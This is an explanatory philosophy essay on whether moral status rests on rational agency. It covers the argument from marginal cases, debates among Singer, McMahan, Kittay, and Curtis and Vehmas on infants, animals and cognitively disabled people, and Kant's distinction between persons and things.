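# Moral status based on rationality, and what it means for infants, animals and cognitively disabled people

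## Moral status and the beings in dispute

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to treat it in certain ways. A stone has no moral status, so smashing it may wrong its owner but not the stone. Adult human beings have moral status, and most people think they have it equally and to the highest degree. Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives them this status. One influential answer is reason, meaning the ability to think about what to do, govern oneself by principles, and make and answer moral claims.

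Newborns lack the rational capacities on which some theories base moral status. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities may never have them, and nearly all animals lack them too. Anyone who holds such a theory has to deny these beings moral status, explain how they qualify after all, or base moral status on something else.

The definition depends mainly on the words "for its own sake". According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an animal has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, a being has moral status if its pleasures and pains count toward that total. Most other philosophers mean something stronger. They think there are reasons to act for the being's sake that are prior to considerations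 of total welfare and can conflict with them, and that a person who ignores those reasons wrongs that being as well as acting wrongly. Nearly all theories that base moral status on reason take this non-utilitarian view.

### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it is a moral agent. The philosopher Tom Regan relied on this distinction in *The Case for Animal Rights* (2004 edition). Regan describes agents as able to apply impartial principles to a choice and then freely do, or fail to do, what those principles require, which is why it is fair to hold them accountable. Patients who are not agents cannot do right or wrong, though they can cause great harm.

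A newborn is the clearest example of a being that can be wronged but cannot wrong others. Warren (1989), in *The Moral Significance of Birth*, noted that infants often turn away from bright lights and respond to voices, touch and taste, but probably do not yet think or have a sense of who they are. A newborn whose crying keeps a household awake for a month has done nothing wrong, but an adult who shakes him to make him stop wrongs him as well as his parents.

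Almost everyone accepts that newborns are moral patients in this sense. Regan later narrows the term to patients with beliefs, desires, memory and some sense of their own future, because his argument is about them. Philosophers disagree about how much protection patients have if they are not also agents. Some think that moral status must be symmetrical, so a being has claims on others only if it can answer their claims in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, that condition would exclude infants, young children and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities.

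### What full moral status demands

Full moral status is the highest moral status, which people usually grant to adult humans, and all who have it have it equally. Philosophers often call beings with this status "persons", so in this literature one can ask without contradiction whether some human being or animal is a person.

Full moral status mainly protects a being against interference. It creates a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. One may not kill a stranger to save several other people, and the pleasure a killer would get is not even a weak reason in favor of killing. The presumption can give way, perhaps when a very large number of lives depend on it, but even then there is still something to regret. Full moral status also allows some paternalism. On the usual view a seven-year-old has it, and her parents may still take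 her to the dentist against her will.

Some philosophers think full moral status also gives others a strong reason to aid the being that has it. Many more things can outweigh this reason than can outweigh the presumption against killing. If a rescuer can spare only one of two beings the same amount of harm, and the cases are otherwise alike, she has more reason to choose the one with full moral status. Fewer philosophers mention the last part, a strong reason to treat such beings fairly. Someone handing out food to people has to consider whether the division is just, but a farmer dividing feed between his cows and chickens does not.

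These comparisons may not show a difference in moral status. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is a much greater loss for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. That difference could by itself explain why a person may have far more reason to save a woman from drowning than to save a rabbit. McMahan does think that the two differ in status, but he argues for that separately. A larger loss also doesn't always make a killing more wrong. People usually think that killing an old man is as wrong as killing a young one, although the young man loses more years.

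There may be grades of moral status below full status. A chicken, for example, might have a claim not to be caused pain but no claim against being killed painlessly. Kant and Regan both recognize only one grade of moral status, but they disagree about who has it.

### Protection for the sake of someone else

In a short essay, also titled *The Case for Animal Rights* (on The Animals Voice's site), Regan imagines a neighbor who kicks your dog. On one kind of view, the neighbor wrongs you by upsetting you or damaging your property, but he no more wrongs the dog than he would wrong your car by smashing its windshield. Philosophers call his duty not to kick the dog an indirect duty, because it concerns the dog but he owes it to you. Even if such a duty is strict and keeps the dog perfectly safe, it gives the dog no moral status, because none of the reasons for it is for the dog's sake.

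If infants have no moral status of their own, there are still several reasons to look after a newborn whose parents have abandoned him in a railway station, but they all concern other people. Killing an infant would ordinarily harm his parents terribly, though these parents have gone. It might also make the killer callous, or make people less tender with other children, who would then grow up to treat the rest of us badly. A couple may want to adopt him.

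Mary Anne Warren, whose remarks on newborns appear above, followed this line of thought further than most. In a 1982 postscript to *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, she argued that a newborn is not yet a person, but that killing one is almost never justified in a country like the United States. Her reasons were that many people are eager to adopt, and that most people would rather pay taxes for the care of a child nobody adopts than let him die. But in a society too poor to care for an infant without endangering the survival of its existing members, and with no other society willing to help, she thought that killing him or letting him die was "not necessarily wrong". The two conclusions differ only because of the circumstances of the people around the infant.

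Warren also gave a reason for protecting newborns that concerns the infants themselves. She thought they are so close to being persons that killing one needs a very strong justification, as killing a chimpanzee or a dolphin does. In the 1989 paper she went on to question the assumption that only a being's own inner properties can ground its rights, and counted its entry into a social world as relevant too. Even so, she described the newborn as a being whom it is appropriate to treat *as if* he had a stronger right to life than his own properties could justify.

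Moral status in the strict sense does not depend on who cares about the being that has it. A child's moral status gives every moral agent, human or not, a reason not to kill the child. A parent has a second reason, which comes from being the child's parent. Some philosophers have tried to protect people with severe cognitive disabilities using only the second kind of reason. They argue that relatives have a duty to treat the disabled person as an equal, and that strangers must respect that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability objects that a disabled person whose relatives die or abandon him has little left to appeal to.

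### Rational agency and its neighbors

Rational agency is the capacity to choose ends and to govern one's actions by reasons or principles. A being with this capacity can ask whether wanting something is a good enough reason to pursue it, and sometimes give up the pursuit because it isn't.

The capacity to weigh reasons is different from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn is sentient, and presumably so is a mouse, but neither weighs reasons. Weighing reasons is also different from intelligence, if that means skill at solving problems. An animal may be very good at working out how to get what it wants without ever asking whether it should want it. Nor is weighing reasons the same as self-awareness, a grasp of oneself as a subject who continues through time. Regan credits many mammals with memory, plans and a sense of their own future, but denies that they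 can act on moral principles.

Writers in this field often fail to distinguish these capacities, partly because ordinary adults have all of them. Warren listed consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness as the marks of a person, and suggested that the first two might be enough. None of these marks depends on species, and she thought people should be ready to recognize self-aware robots or computers as persons if anyone built them. The capacity a theory picks affects when a child qualifies. If the test is sentience, newborns already pass. The philosopher Michael Tooley, whom Warren discusses, thought that self-awareness begins at about three months and that a strong right to life begins then. If the test is the ability to reason about one's ends, a child qualifies much later.

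Moral agency may require more than the ability to plan one's life. Some psychopaths can plan carefully and yet seem unable to be moved by other people's moral claims. Philosophers disagree about whether they are full rational agents, since their failure to respond to moral reasons could also be described as a defect of reason.

### Three ways to tie status to reason

Philosophers who think that reason confers moral status do not agree on why it should, and their views fall into three broad families.

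- *Respect for rational nature.* Following the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, these philosophers hold that the capacity to set ends by reason has a dignity which everyone must respect, so that nobody may treat a being who has it as a mere means.
- *Agreement for mutual advantage.* Contractarians hold that moral rules are the ones self-interested parties would accept because each does better under them, which makes the parties to the bargain the ones whom the rules protect in the first place.
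- *Justifiability to others.* Contractualists hold that moral rules are those that can be justified to each person, or that free and equal persons would agree to under fair conditions.

In practice, these families of theories tend to grant moral status to much the same beings, but for different reasons, so they differ in how they can include others. A Kantian considers what a being is, while a contractarian must also consider what others stand to gain from dealing with it. Many contractualists base moral status on the capacity to take part in relations of mutual recognition. A being doesn't have to exercise that capacity, so a man alone on a desert island keeps his full moral status even though nobody is there to recognize it.

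### Who is in dispute

The moral status of adults without cognitive impairments is no longer in dispute. People have denied the status of foreigners, racial minorities, women and physically disabled people, but theories based on reason can easily explain why that was a mistake, since members of all these groups reason as well as anyone. As far as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability records, no serious philosopher now argues that blindness, deafness or depression lowers a person's moral status.

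Most people think that infants and conscious people with cognitive impairments, however severe, have full moral status, and that most animals do not. There is no such agreement about fetuses, humans who can never be conscious, or great apes. Infants are the hardest group for theories based on reason to set aside, because everyone has been an infant and all infants lack the capacity to reason. Animals are the most numerous and varied group. Regan deliberately drew a cautious line for his argument at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, and said he did not know where the real line was.

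People with advanced dementia also lack capacities that these theories value, but they raise separate questions because they once had them. Suppose a woman writes, while she is well, that she wants no treatment to prolong her life if she develops dementia, and years later she has dementia and seems content. Can she keep the status she had as a reasoner when she can no longer reason, and how much authority does her earlier self have over her later one? These questions don't arise for someone who never reasoned, so philosophers usually restrict the discussion of disability to conditions that begin at birth or soon after.

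Even then, the moral status of most people with cognitive disabilities is not in question. Those who think full moral status requires self-awareness and the ability to reason about action generally accept that people with mild or moderate disabilities have enough of both to meet the threshold. How far anyone exceeds the threshold is supposed to make no difference.

The remaining category, which philosophers call radical cognitive disability, covers lifelong disabilities that prevent a person from developing the capacities said to confer full moral status. Philosophers stipulate that these capacities are missing and then ask what would follow for a human being who lacked them. Clinicians instead classify intellectual disability by scores on intelligence tests or by how well someone copes with everyday tasks, and a label such as "severe" or "profound" does not establish whether the person is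 aware of herself or acts for reasons. Tests can miss unusual forms of thought, especially in people who do not speak, and there is no agreed standard for what evidence would show that a capacity is absent. It is disputed whether any actual person fits the philosophical category.

The stipulation lets philosophers argue about what reason has to do with moral status without first settling what goes on in a particular person's mind. Disability scholars, including the philosopher Eva Kittay, reply that it cannot fully keep real people out of the argument. They say readers will take the words to refer to real people, so claims that rely on the definition can still hurt those people and those who love them.

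## The argument from marginal cases, premise by premise

A theory that bases full moral status on reason leaves out newborns, and an obvious repair is to choose a less demanding capacity that they do have, such as sentience. But a great many animals are sentient too, so whoever makes this repair has to grant them full moral status as well, or find some further reason not to. The argument from marginal cases, also called the argument from species overlap, is the general version of this difficulty. It concerns four claims:

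1. A being's moral status depends only on its own capacities, so two beings with the same relevant capacities have the same moral status.
2. Every human being has full moral status.
3. No nonhuman animal has full moral status.
4. Some human beings and some animals have the same relevant capacities.

Many people find all four claims plausible, but they cannot all be true. A human and an animal that fit claim 4 have the same relevant capacities, so by claim 1 they have the same moral status. By claim 2 the human has full moral status, so the animal does too, which contradicts claim 3.

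The contradiction arises whichever capacities are relevant. Suppose the test is language. Norcross (2000), in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, discusses the philosopher R. G. Frey, who held that believing something means thinking that some sentence is true, so creatures without language have no beliefs. Frey accepted that this applies to human infants as well as to cats. Anyone who used his test to deny moral status to cats would have to deny it to infants too.

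Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies* ("the failure of the replies to the argument from species overlap"), claimed that no criterion applies to all humans and only humans, unless it does so by definition or observers cannot check it. Being human applies to all and only humans by definition. Many people believe that having a soul does too, but nobody can check. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, asked when in the course of evolution the first soul appeared and what happens to an embryo's soul when the embryo splits into twins, and he thought that nobody has good answers.

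### Which claim to give up

Nothing about animals follows yet. The four claims are inconsistent, and somebody still has to decide which of them is false.

A person could give up the claim that no animal has full moral status. She would still hold that all humans have equal moral status, but she would extend that status to every animal whose capacities match those of some human. Which animals she has to include depends on the least capable human she wants to protect. If that human has roughly the awareness of a mouse, she will have to say that killing a mouse is about as serious as killing a person.

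She could instead give up the claim that every human being has full moral status. Few philosophers like this option, but some have accepted it. Frey, who defended animal experiments, wrote in the 1980s that he could find no principle that makes every human life worth more than every animal life. He reluctantly concluded that people who approve of experiments on animals must be prepared to consider experimenting on some human beings.

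Someone who rejects the argument could also deny that moral status depends only on a being's own capacities. A cognitively disabled human and an animal might then have the same capacities but different moral status, because of the human's species or relationships with other people. Whoever takes this view has to explain what the extra fact is and why it should matter so much.

Philosophers who base full moral status on rational agency hold that status depends on individual capacities, and they require capacities that no newborn has. Unless they loosen that requirement, they must deny that every human being has full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability, most of those who base status on individual attributes welcome the conclusion that the present gap in treatment between "higher" animals and cognitively disabled humans is unjustifiable. Many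 of them would close it mainly by treating animals better.

One can also deny claim 4 and say that no human being really has the same relevant capacities as an animal. Kittay takes roughly this position.

### Versions old and new

The argument is much older than its name. In a treatise against eating meat, the third-century Greek philosopher Porphyry wrote that many humans live by their senses alone, without reason. He complained that people still think they owe these humans justice but deny owing any to the ox that pulls the plough. *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality* (Dombrowski, 2022) treats him as an early source of the argument. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, similarly wrote that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old infant, and he concluded that what should count is whether a being can suffer.

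Jan Narveson, a Canadian contractarian who rejected the argument, introduced the name "marginal cases" in 1977. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* calls the label misleading and highly inaccurate. Infancy, for example, is not a marginal case of human life, since everyone goes through it. Horta (2014), in *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, has another reason for preferring "species overlap". The older name makes people think the argument is only about capacities, and he argues that it applies equally to views on which humans matter because of their special relations to one another. Some humans, such as a hermit whom nobody knows or loves, have no such relations.

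The argument's modern history began with Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), in which he asked whether experimenters would be willing to use an orphaned human infant in place of an adult ape or dog. If not, he thought, their readiness to use the animal was simply discrimination. Regan defended a version of the argument a few years later. In *Beyond Prejudice* (1995), the philosopher Evelyn Pluhar distinguished two forms of the argument that people had often confused.

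The conditional form of the argument concludes, from claims 1 and 4 alone, that if the humans in question have a certain moral status, then so do animals with the same relevant capacities. The categorical form adds the premise that these humans do have full moral status, and concludes that the animals have it too. Singer can use the conditional form without believing in rights, because he thinks the underlying consideration is equal interests. Regan needs something closer to the categorical form, because he wants to show that animals have rights. *The Argument from Species Overlap*, a Virginia Tech thesis, points out that Singer, Regan and Pluhar all accept that beings with similar morally relevant characteristics have similar moral significance. Their moral theories are otherwise quite different.

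The philosopher Julia Tanner claims less for the argument than its defenders sometimes do. *The Argument from Marginal Cases* (Tanner 2011) concludes that either animals and marginal humans are both morally considerable or neither group is. Being morally considerable is much less than having full moral status, so someone could accept her conclusion and still think that it is worse to kill a disabled human than a pig. Her earlier paper, *Marginal Humans, the Argument from Kinds and the Similarity Argument*, held that the failure of the usual replies shifts the burden of proof onto people who say that all humans have moral status and no animals do, but does not prove that animals have it.

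### A vaccine trial

Suppose researchers want to test a vaccine against a form of hepatitis. They plan to vaccinate the subject, infect it with the virus, take needle samples from its liver every few weeks, and then kill it to examine the organs. Laboratories did similar research on chimpanzees for decades. The United States government stopped supporting invasive chimpanzee research in 2015, but laboratories there and elsewhere still use monkeys in painful and often lethal experiments, and the reasoning applies to them too.

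The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out the rules that most people accept. Primate research is acceptable if it could contribute significantly to human health and researchers minimize harm to the animals. Researchers may enroll a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research only if she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representative consents. The rule protects her even if she understands the study no better than a chimpanzee would.

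Suppose an ethics committee approves a trial on a chimpanzee, then receives the same proposal for a human being with the same capacities. She feels as much pain and fear as the chimpanzee, remembers as much, and enjoys food and company as much. She has no living relatives. The committee refuses at once, and almost everyone would agree with it. Anyone who defends both decisions has to identify a difference between the human and the chimpanzee that justifies treating them differently.

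Being unable to consent does not distinguish the human from the chimpanzee, because the chimpanzee cannot consent either. Nor can the difference be that she would suffer or lose more, since the stipulation excludes that. She has no family to grieve for her, and the chimpanzee may have had a mother.

Speaking of Research's *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument*, a defense of animal research, suggests two other differences between impaired patients and animals. One is that experiments on impaired patients would distress other people. This is true, but it makes the patients' protection depend on public feeling. Replying to a reader, the post's author conceded that distress over laboratory animals counts too, and that if most people felt as animal rights activists do, there would probably be no animal research. The other difference is that patients' abnormalities vary a great deal, which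 would make a properly controlled study hard to run. This may be a good reason to choose other subjects, but it doesn't explain why experimenting on these patients would be wrong. An ethics committee would still refuse even if researchers found a uniform group of them.

A utilitarian would find the case less puzzling. Norcross holds that a cow's suffering, considered in itself, matters no less than similar human suffering. He also holds that the vaccine must do more good than the trial does harm, and more good than researchers could achieve by other means without the suffering. He thinks only a small fraction of animal experiments would pass this test. Whatever the answer for the hepatitis trial, it would be much the same for both subjects, apart from the effects on other people.

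For everyone else, the only remaining difference is that one subject is human. The committee could reject both proposals, approve both, or explain why being human justifies approving one and not the other.

### Moral individualism and convergence

The American philosopher James Rachels, in *Created from Animals* (1990), gave the name moral individualism to the view that group membership makes no difference in itself. Rachels held that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to.

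McMahan accepts a slightly weaker version. He thinks some relations, such as a parent's to a child, create moral reasons, which he calls agent-relative because they apply only to the people in the relation. But he thinks the basic reasons not to kill or harm someone are agent-neutral, meaning they apply to anyone, and come only from that individual's intrinsic properties.

Moral individualism has consequences for the treatment of both animals and human beings. If it is wrong to do something to a human being because she has certain characteristics, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has them. And if it is permissible to do something to an animal because it lacks certain characteristics, then, other things being equal, it is permissible to do it to a human being who lacks them too. Rachels stated the first consequence openly. McMahan finds the second implied in what Rachels wrote about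 infants with Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. Rachels thought moral individualism implies that many people are mistaken in thinking that the life of such an infant deserves more respect than the life of an intelligent, sensitive chimpanzee.

Most people accept individualism when it raises an individual's moral status. McMahan imagines a genetically unusual animal that turns out to be self-conscious and autonomous, and expects most people to agree that it would have a higher status than other animals, perhaps as high as a human person's. *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument* similarly concedes that it would be hard to refuse an ape that, as in a story by Kafka, spoke fluently and asked to be treated as an equal. People resist the reasoning only when it lowers someone's status. Their position is coherent if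 there are two separate routes to full moral status, having certain capacities and being human, and either is enough. But then the second route needs its own justification.

Speaking of Research also raises two direct objections to moral individualism. The first is that a rock, a dead cat and human remains all lack interests, yet people who don't mind a child kicking a rock would mind him kicking the cat. This seems to show that intrinsic properties are not all that counts. But it does little to weaken McMahan's version, because he claims only that the agent-neutral reasons against killing or harming an individual come from its intrinsic properties. A corpse can't be killed or harmed, and there may be other reasons to treat it with respect. The second objection is that nobody can assess the mind of each child and each squirrel on the road before braking. Drivers do have to go by species,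 but species can be a quick guide to an individual's capacities without being what matters morally. The ethics committee also has more time to decide than a driver does.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan proposed that the treatment of animals and of human beings with the most severe cognitive disabilities should converge. In his view, animals have a higher moral status than people have supposed and these human beings have a lower one, but beliefs about animals need the larger revision.

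It would be more comfortable to raise animals to full moral status than to lower anyone's, but McMahan doesn't do so because of a hard case he raises against himself. Infants with anencephaly lack cerebral hemispheres, and he takes them to have no capacity for consciousness. On the traditional view, killing such an infant is seriously wrong. If that is right, and if status depends on intrinsic properties, then it is also seriously wrong to kill any animal that lacks the capacity for consciousness, presumably including a sponge. McMahan calls this unacceptable, so he has to give up the traditional view about the infant.

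The treatment of humans and animals with similar capacities need not converge in the same direction at every level. Where the human resembles a chimpanzee, a society could extend the human rules to chimpanzees, which would hinder medicine somewhat but leave the human no worse off. At the level of anencephaly, it seems that the human standard would have to fall. The difficult cases lie in between, with conscious humans whose capacities might be like those of rats or mice. Giving those animals human protections would end most biomedical research. Lowering the humans to the animals' standard would, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, permit researchers to use them in any harmful experiment they may perform on comparable animals. Most thoughtful people would find even a slight lowering abhorrent. McMahan's allowance for special relations would not help an orphan.

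### Species as the relevant difference

Anyone who thinks the committee was right about both subjects will want to say that species itself is a relevant difference. Tanner has examined this reply at length. *The marginal cases argument* (Tanner, 2009) starts from the fact that people kill, eat and experiment on pigs and sheep but not human beings. She argues that without a morally relevant difference, this looks like bigotry, just as treating people differently by race or sex would be.

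The argument then depends on whether species is a difference that matters morally or is more like race. Biologists define a species by ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, and McMahan finds it hard to see how any of these could be important in itself. The two-routes position has the same problem. Suppose a geneticist found that an ordinary seven-year-old belonged, by some technical criterion, to another species. Nobody would think it had become less wrong to hurt her. But this example shows only that being human is not necessary for full moral status, and someone who thinks species matters can agree, because he claims that being human is sufficient. Testing that claim requires a human who has none of the girl's other qualities, and those are the cases where people's convictions conflict.

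He may say that he never meant bare biology. Some philosophers hold that an individual's status follows from the nature of its kind, and others that the relation between humans is somewhat like that between members of a family. McMahan responds to the second view by placing species membership on a scale of relations. At one end is the relation of parent to child, which nearly everyone thinks morally important. Nobody cares about belonging to the same animal kingdom, and people now think that belonging to the same race is a bad basis for loyalty. McMahan puts species close to race because fellow members of a species need not know each other or share any values.

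Another defense of partiality for human beings is that it might be useful, because it makes people kinder to the weakest of them. McMahan replies that few people are so severely disabled that they depend on this partiality for their protection, while a vast number of animals suffer because humans regard them mainly as means. He thinks the partiality does more harm than good. He may well be right, but he assumes that the same attitude causes both effects. People might care for disabled strangers as they do now and still treat animals much better.

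### Kittay's objections

Eva Kittay objects to the comparison itself. She writes as a philosopher and as the mother of Sesha, a woman with severe cognitive disabilities. In *The personal is philosophical is political* (2009), she describes the "landmines" she met when she brought that experience into philosophy. She considers whether to go on, and defends doing so as part of the largely invisible work of caring that disabled people and their families do.

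Kittay complains that philosophers who compare severely disabled people with animals are ill-informed. They tend to describe these people by listing what they cannot do, often without having spent time with any of them. She has asked her colleagues to learn about the people they use as examples and to admit what they do not know. She and McMahan disagree about whether the kinds of evidence researchers use to judge animal minds are equally good for judging human ones. Someone who has lived for years with a person who does not speak may notice signs that a stranger would miss. Parents can also see what they hope to see, which is a reason to check their reports but not to leave them out.

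She also objects that the comparison is harmful, because people have long compared others to animals to degrade them. Most philosophers who use the argument want to help animals, and many say so, but a reader may remember only that a professor likened disabled people to dogs. Some critics add that the comparison is unnecessary. If factory farming is wrong because pigs suffer, one can say so without mentioning disabled people. Even some advocates for animals have doubts. *Marginal cases on trial*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the argument as the one opponents must refute, yet recommends emphasizing alternatives more.

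Pointing to suffering, however, does not answer an opponent who admits that pigs suffer but says their suffering counts for less because they cannot reason. A natural reply is to ask about humans who cannot reason either. Asking about newborns spares disabled people the comparison, but the opponent may say that newborns count because they normally grow up to reason. The next step is to ask about a human being who will never reason, and the Tay-Sachs infant is as clear an example as a human being with a lifelong disability. The harm Kittay describes is therefore a good reason to choose examples carefully and describe them accurately, but not a reason to think that the four claims are consistent.

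She also attacks claim 4 directly. In a manuscript that McMahan quotes, she speculates that we cannot say "with any certainty" of any individual both that he is human and that he has the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan replied that psychological capacities depend on structures in the brain. Anencephalic infants have no consciousness, and other people have capacities that exceed those of the cleverest apes, so it would be surprising if no human brain ever developed to a point in between. He later added that a human brain develops continuously before and after birth, so in some people development has very probably stopped before the morally relevant capacities appeared.

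McMahan and Kittay can both be right, because McMahan argues that such people probably exist, and the words he quotes from Kittay are about whether anyone could identify them. McMahan's conclusion is enough for the argument to work as an objection to theories of moral status. Arguably, it would be enough for such people to be merely possible, since a theory on which they would lack full moral status could still be criticized for that. But to treat an actual person as having a lower status, a hospital or legislature would have to know that she lacked the capacities in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the uncertainty about any actual person as daunting, except possibly in extreme cases like anencephaly.

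Kittay also disagrees with McMahan about claim 1, because she thinks relations among human beings help to ground moral status. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies*, an article on their debate, describes it as futile to try to prove that one side has the absolute truth, and suggests that philosophers would do better to discuss the convictions behind the two positions.

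### Certainty about human equality

If the dispute comes down to convictions, perhaps the firmest one should win. Curtis and Vehmas (2016) defend this idea on behalf of people with profound intellectual disabilities in *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*. They admit that they have no fully satisfying theory of why all humans have equal status. They also admit that the most satisfying account they know, on which status comes only from intrinsic properties, implies that some humans lack equal status. They deny that this obliges them to change their minds.

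Curtis and Vehmas follow the philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. A sceptic argues that nobody knows that they have hands, because nobody can rule out that the external world is an illusion. As Curtis and Vehmas read him, Moore replies that he is surer that he knows he has hands than he is of the sceptic's premises. A valid argument can persuade only someone who is more confident that its premises are true than that its conclusion is false. So Moore may reject the sceptic's argument even if he can't say where it goes wrong.

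Curtis and Vehmas apply this to the proposition that humans have equal moral status, higher than that of animals. To show how firmly people believe it, they imagine human steaks on a supermarket counter. Shoppers would be revolted whether the meat came from an ordinary adult, a newborn or a person with a profound disability. They say few people would deny that farming humans is worse than farming animals, even among those who think both are wrong. Their proposition combines claims 2 and 3. They think it plausible that some humans and some animals are psychologically equivalent, so they reject the claim that status depends only on individual capacities.

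A slave owner could have reasoned in the same way, since he too was confident and could doubt the premises of the philosophical arguments against him. Curtis and Vehmas answer that many people accepted slavery because of false beliefs, for example that black people were less intelligent, and that empirical evidence refuted these beliefs. They say nobody has found a comparable factual error behind the belief in human superiority. But false beliefs cannot be the whole explanation of what was wrong with the slave owner's conviction, because even if he had been right about intelligence, slavery would still have been wrong and his confidence would still have been no defense of it.

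They also reject the charge of speciesism. Someone can believe that humans rank higher without believing that this is simply because of their species. She may think there is a good explanation that nobody has found yet.

In *Having hands and moral status* (2016), A. J. Roberts objected that this strategy gives nobody a new reason to believe in human equality, and suggested that a believer in ghosts could use it to ignore optics and psychology. He also argued that a sceptic offers no better alternative to the belief that Moore has hands, whereas a rival theory of moral status is a positive alternative, and the arguments for it can tip the balance. In *The Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, Curtis and Vehmas agree that the strategy is purely defensive, but say that empirical evidence, such as the evidence against ghosts, can still defeat a confident belief. They also say that Roberts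 misread Moore, who was defending the claim to *know* that he has hands, and that the sceptic does offer arguments against that claim.

This seems a fair reply about Moore, but it doesn't remove all of the difficulty. Almost nothing in ordinary life supports the sceptic about hands. But the idea that individual characteristics matter more than group membership is supported by strong convictions, including those that lead people to condemn racism and side with Kafka's ape. McMahan holds that even firm convictions about moral status are open to scrutiny, especially where they conflict with others that people hold just as deeply. Singer goes further and gives such intuitions no presumptive weight because, he argues, evolution produced them. Curtis and Vehmas answer that this argument would undermine every ordinary moral belief, including those Singer relies on.

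Curtis and Vehmas also defend two beliefs as if they were one. Someone can be certain that all human beings are equals and much less sure that every animal ranks below them. She would keep the first belief and raise the status of animals, and the appeal to certainty would not count against her. Curtis and Vehmas partly concede this. They insist that pigs and cows must rank below humans, but they allow that most people might learn to live with the belief that the higher primates are our equals. If so, the appeal to certainty gives the ethics committee no reason to approve the hepatitis trial on the chimpanzee.

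## Kant on persons, things and animals

The most influential argument that human beings rank above other animals because they are rational comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant divides natural beings into persons and things. Persons are rational beings, and nobody may use them merely as means. Things are beings without reason, including both horses and rivers, and they have only relative worth, as means to what somebody wants.

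For Kant, things have a price, which means that something else can replace them as an equivalent. If a farmer's plough horse dies and he buys another that pulls as well and that he likes as much, then on this view he has lost nothing that mattered. Persons have dignity, a worth that has no equivalent. Kant says that many admired human qualities, including skill, wit and a lively imagination, have only a price. His examples of what has dignity are keeping promises and being kind on principle rather than from instinct.

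Kant's argument for the special standing of persons starts from the ends people happen to have, such as money or a holiday. These have worth only because somebody wants them, so they cannot support a command that binds everyone. If there is such a command, there must be something that everyone has reason to treat as an end, whatever else they want. Kant says that each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as such an end, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. From this he draws the principle now known as the formula of humanity, which requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

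A woman weighing her choices therefore has to grant other people the standing she claims for herself, because they weigh choices too. So far, the argument gives her no reason to grant that standing to a newborn, who does not weigh choices, or to a dog.

### What "humanity" means

Kant used the word "humanity" to mean rational nature. Commentators agree on this, according to Dean's *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*. Rational nature is not limited to human beings, since Kant thought that God was rational and that other planets might have rational inhabitants. Being biologically human is also not enough to have it. Dean's example is a patient in a permanent vegetative state, who lacks even the most minimal rationality.

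Commentators disagree about which part of rational nature the formula protects. Elsewhere Kant distinguishes three predispositions in human beings. Animality gives them instincts for survival, procreation and company. Humanity is the capacity to set ends, find means to them and organize the ends into a whole, which he calls happiness. Personality is the capacity to give oneself moral laws and to be accountable for following them. The American philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood think the formula protects the capacity to set ends. Dean finds this odd, because someone can set ends and still choose against the principles that his own reason gives. He also points to Kant's statement that dignity belongs only to morality and to "humanity, insofar as it is capable of morality".

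Which test we use matters for young children. A four-year-old who decides to build a tower and goes to find more bricks has set an end and looked for the means. She may well pass the test of setting ends, at least if it doesn't require much reflection on whether the tower is worth building. She is much less likely to pass a test of moral capacity. In the version Dean describes, that capacity includes a power of choice, a reason that presents moral principles as binding, and a feeling of respect for those principles strong enough to counter other desires. A psychopath may also pass the first test and fail the second.

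Dean himself favors a still more demanding reading, on which a being is an end in itself only if it is committed to acting morally. This seems to deny that status to ordinary adults who behave badly. He admits that the reading looks moralistic, but denies that it has the repugnant consequences people expect. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives a reason from Kant why it need not have them. Kant held that nobody can be certain of anyone's fundamental moral disposition, so nobody is entitled to treat people who seem to have bad characters as mere means.

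That protection would help wicked people more than it helps infants, because a swindler's deepest commitments may be hidden from everyone, whereas a day-old baby clearly has none. If "humanity" means a capacity that a being can use now, newborns lack it on all these readings, as do dogs and anyone who fits the category of radical cognitive disability.

### Duties about animals, owed to people

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant gave a more direct argument that people owe nothing to animals. He held that when I have a duty to someone, that person's will constrains mine, so human beings can have duties only to human beings. In *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture she later developed into a book, Korsgaard (2004) points out that Kant denies that animals are ends in themselves because they cannot place anyone under an obligation, and that he does not start from the idea that they are worth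 little. A newborn cannot place anyone under an obligation by an act of will either.

Kant's practical advice about animals is gentler than one would expect from this. He allows people to kill animals, but only quickly, without pain and never for sport, and to make them work, but not beyond their strength. He condemns painful experiments done for mere speculation when the same end could be reached another way. He thinks an old horse or dog that has served a family well deserves gratitude, as if it were a member of the household, and he harshly criticizes owners who shoot such animals when they are no longer useful. He sometimes told his students that the philosopher Leibniz carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it.

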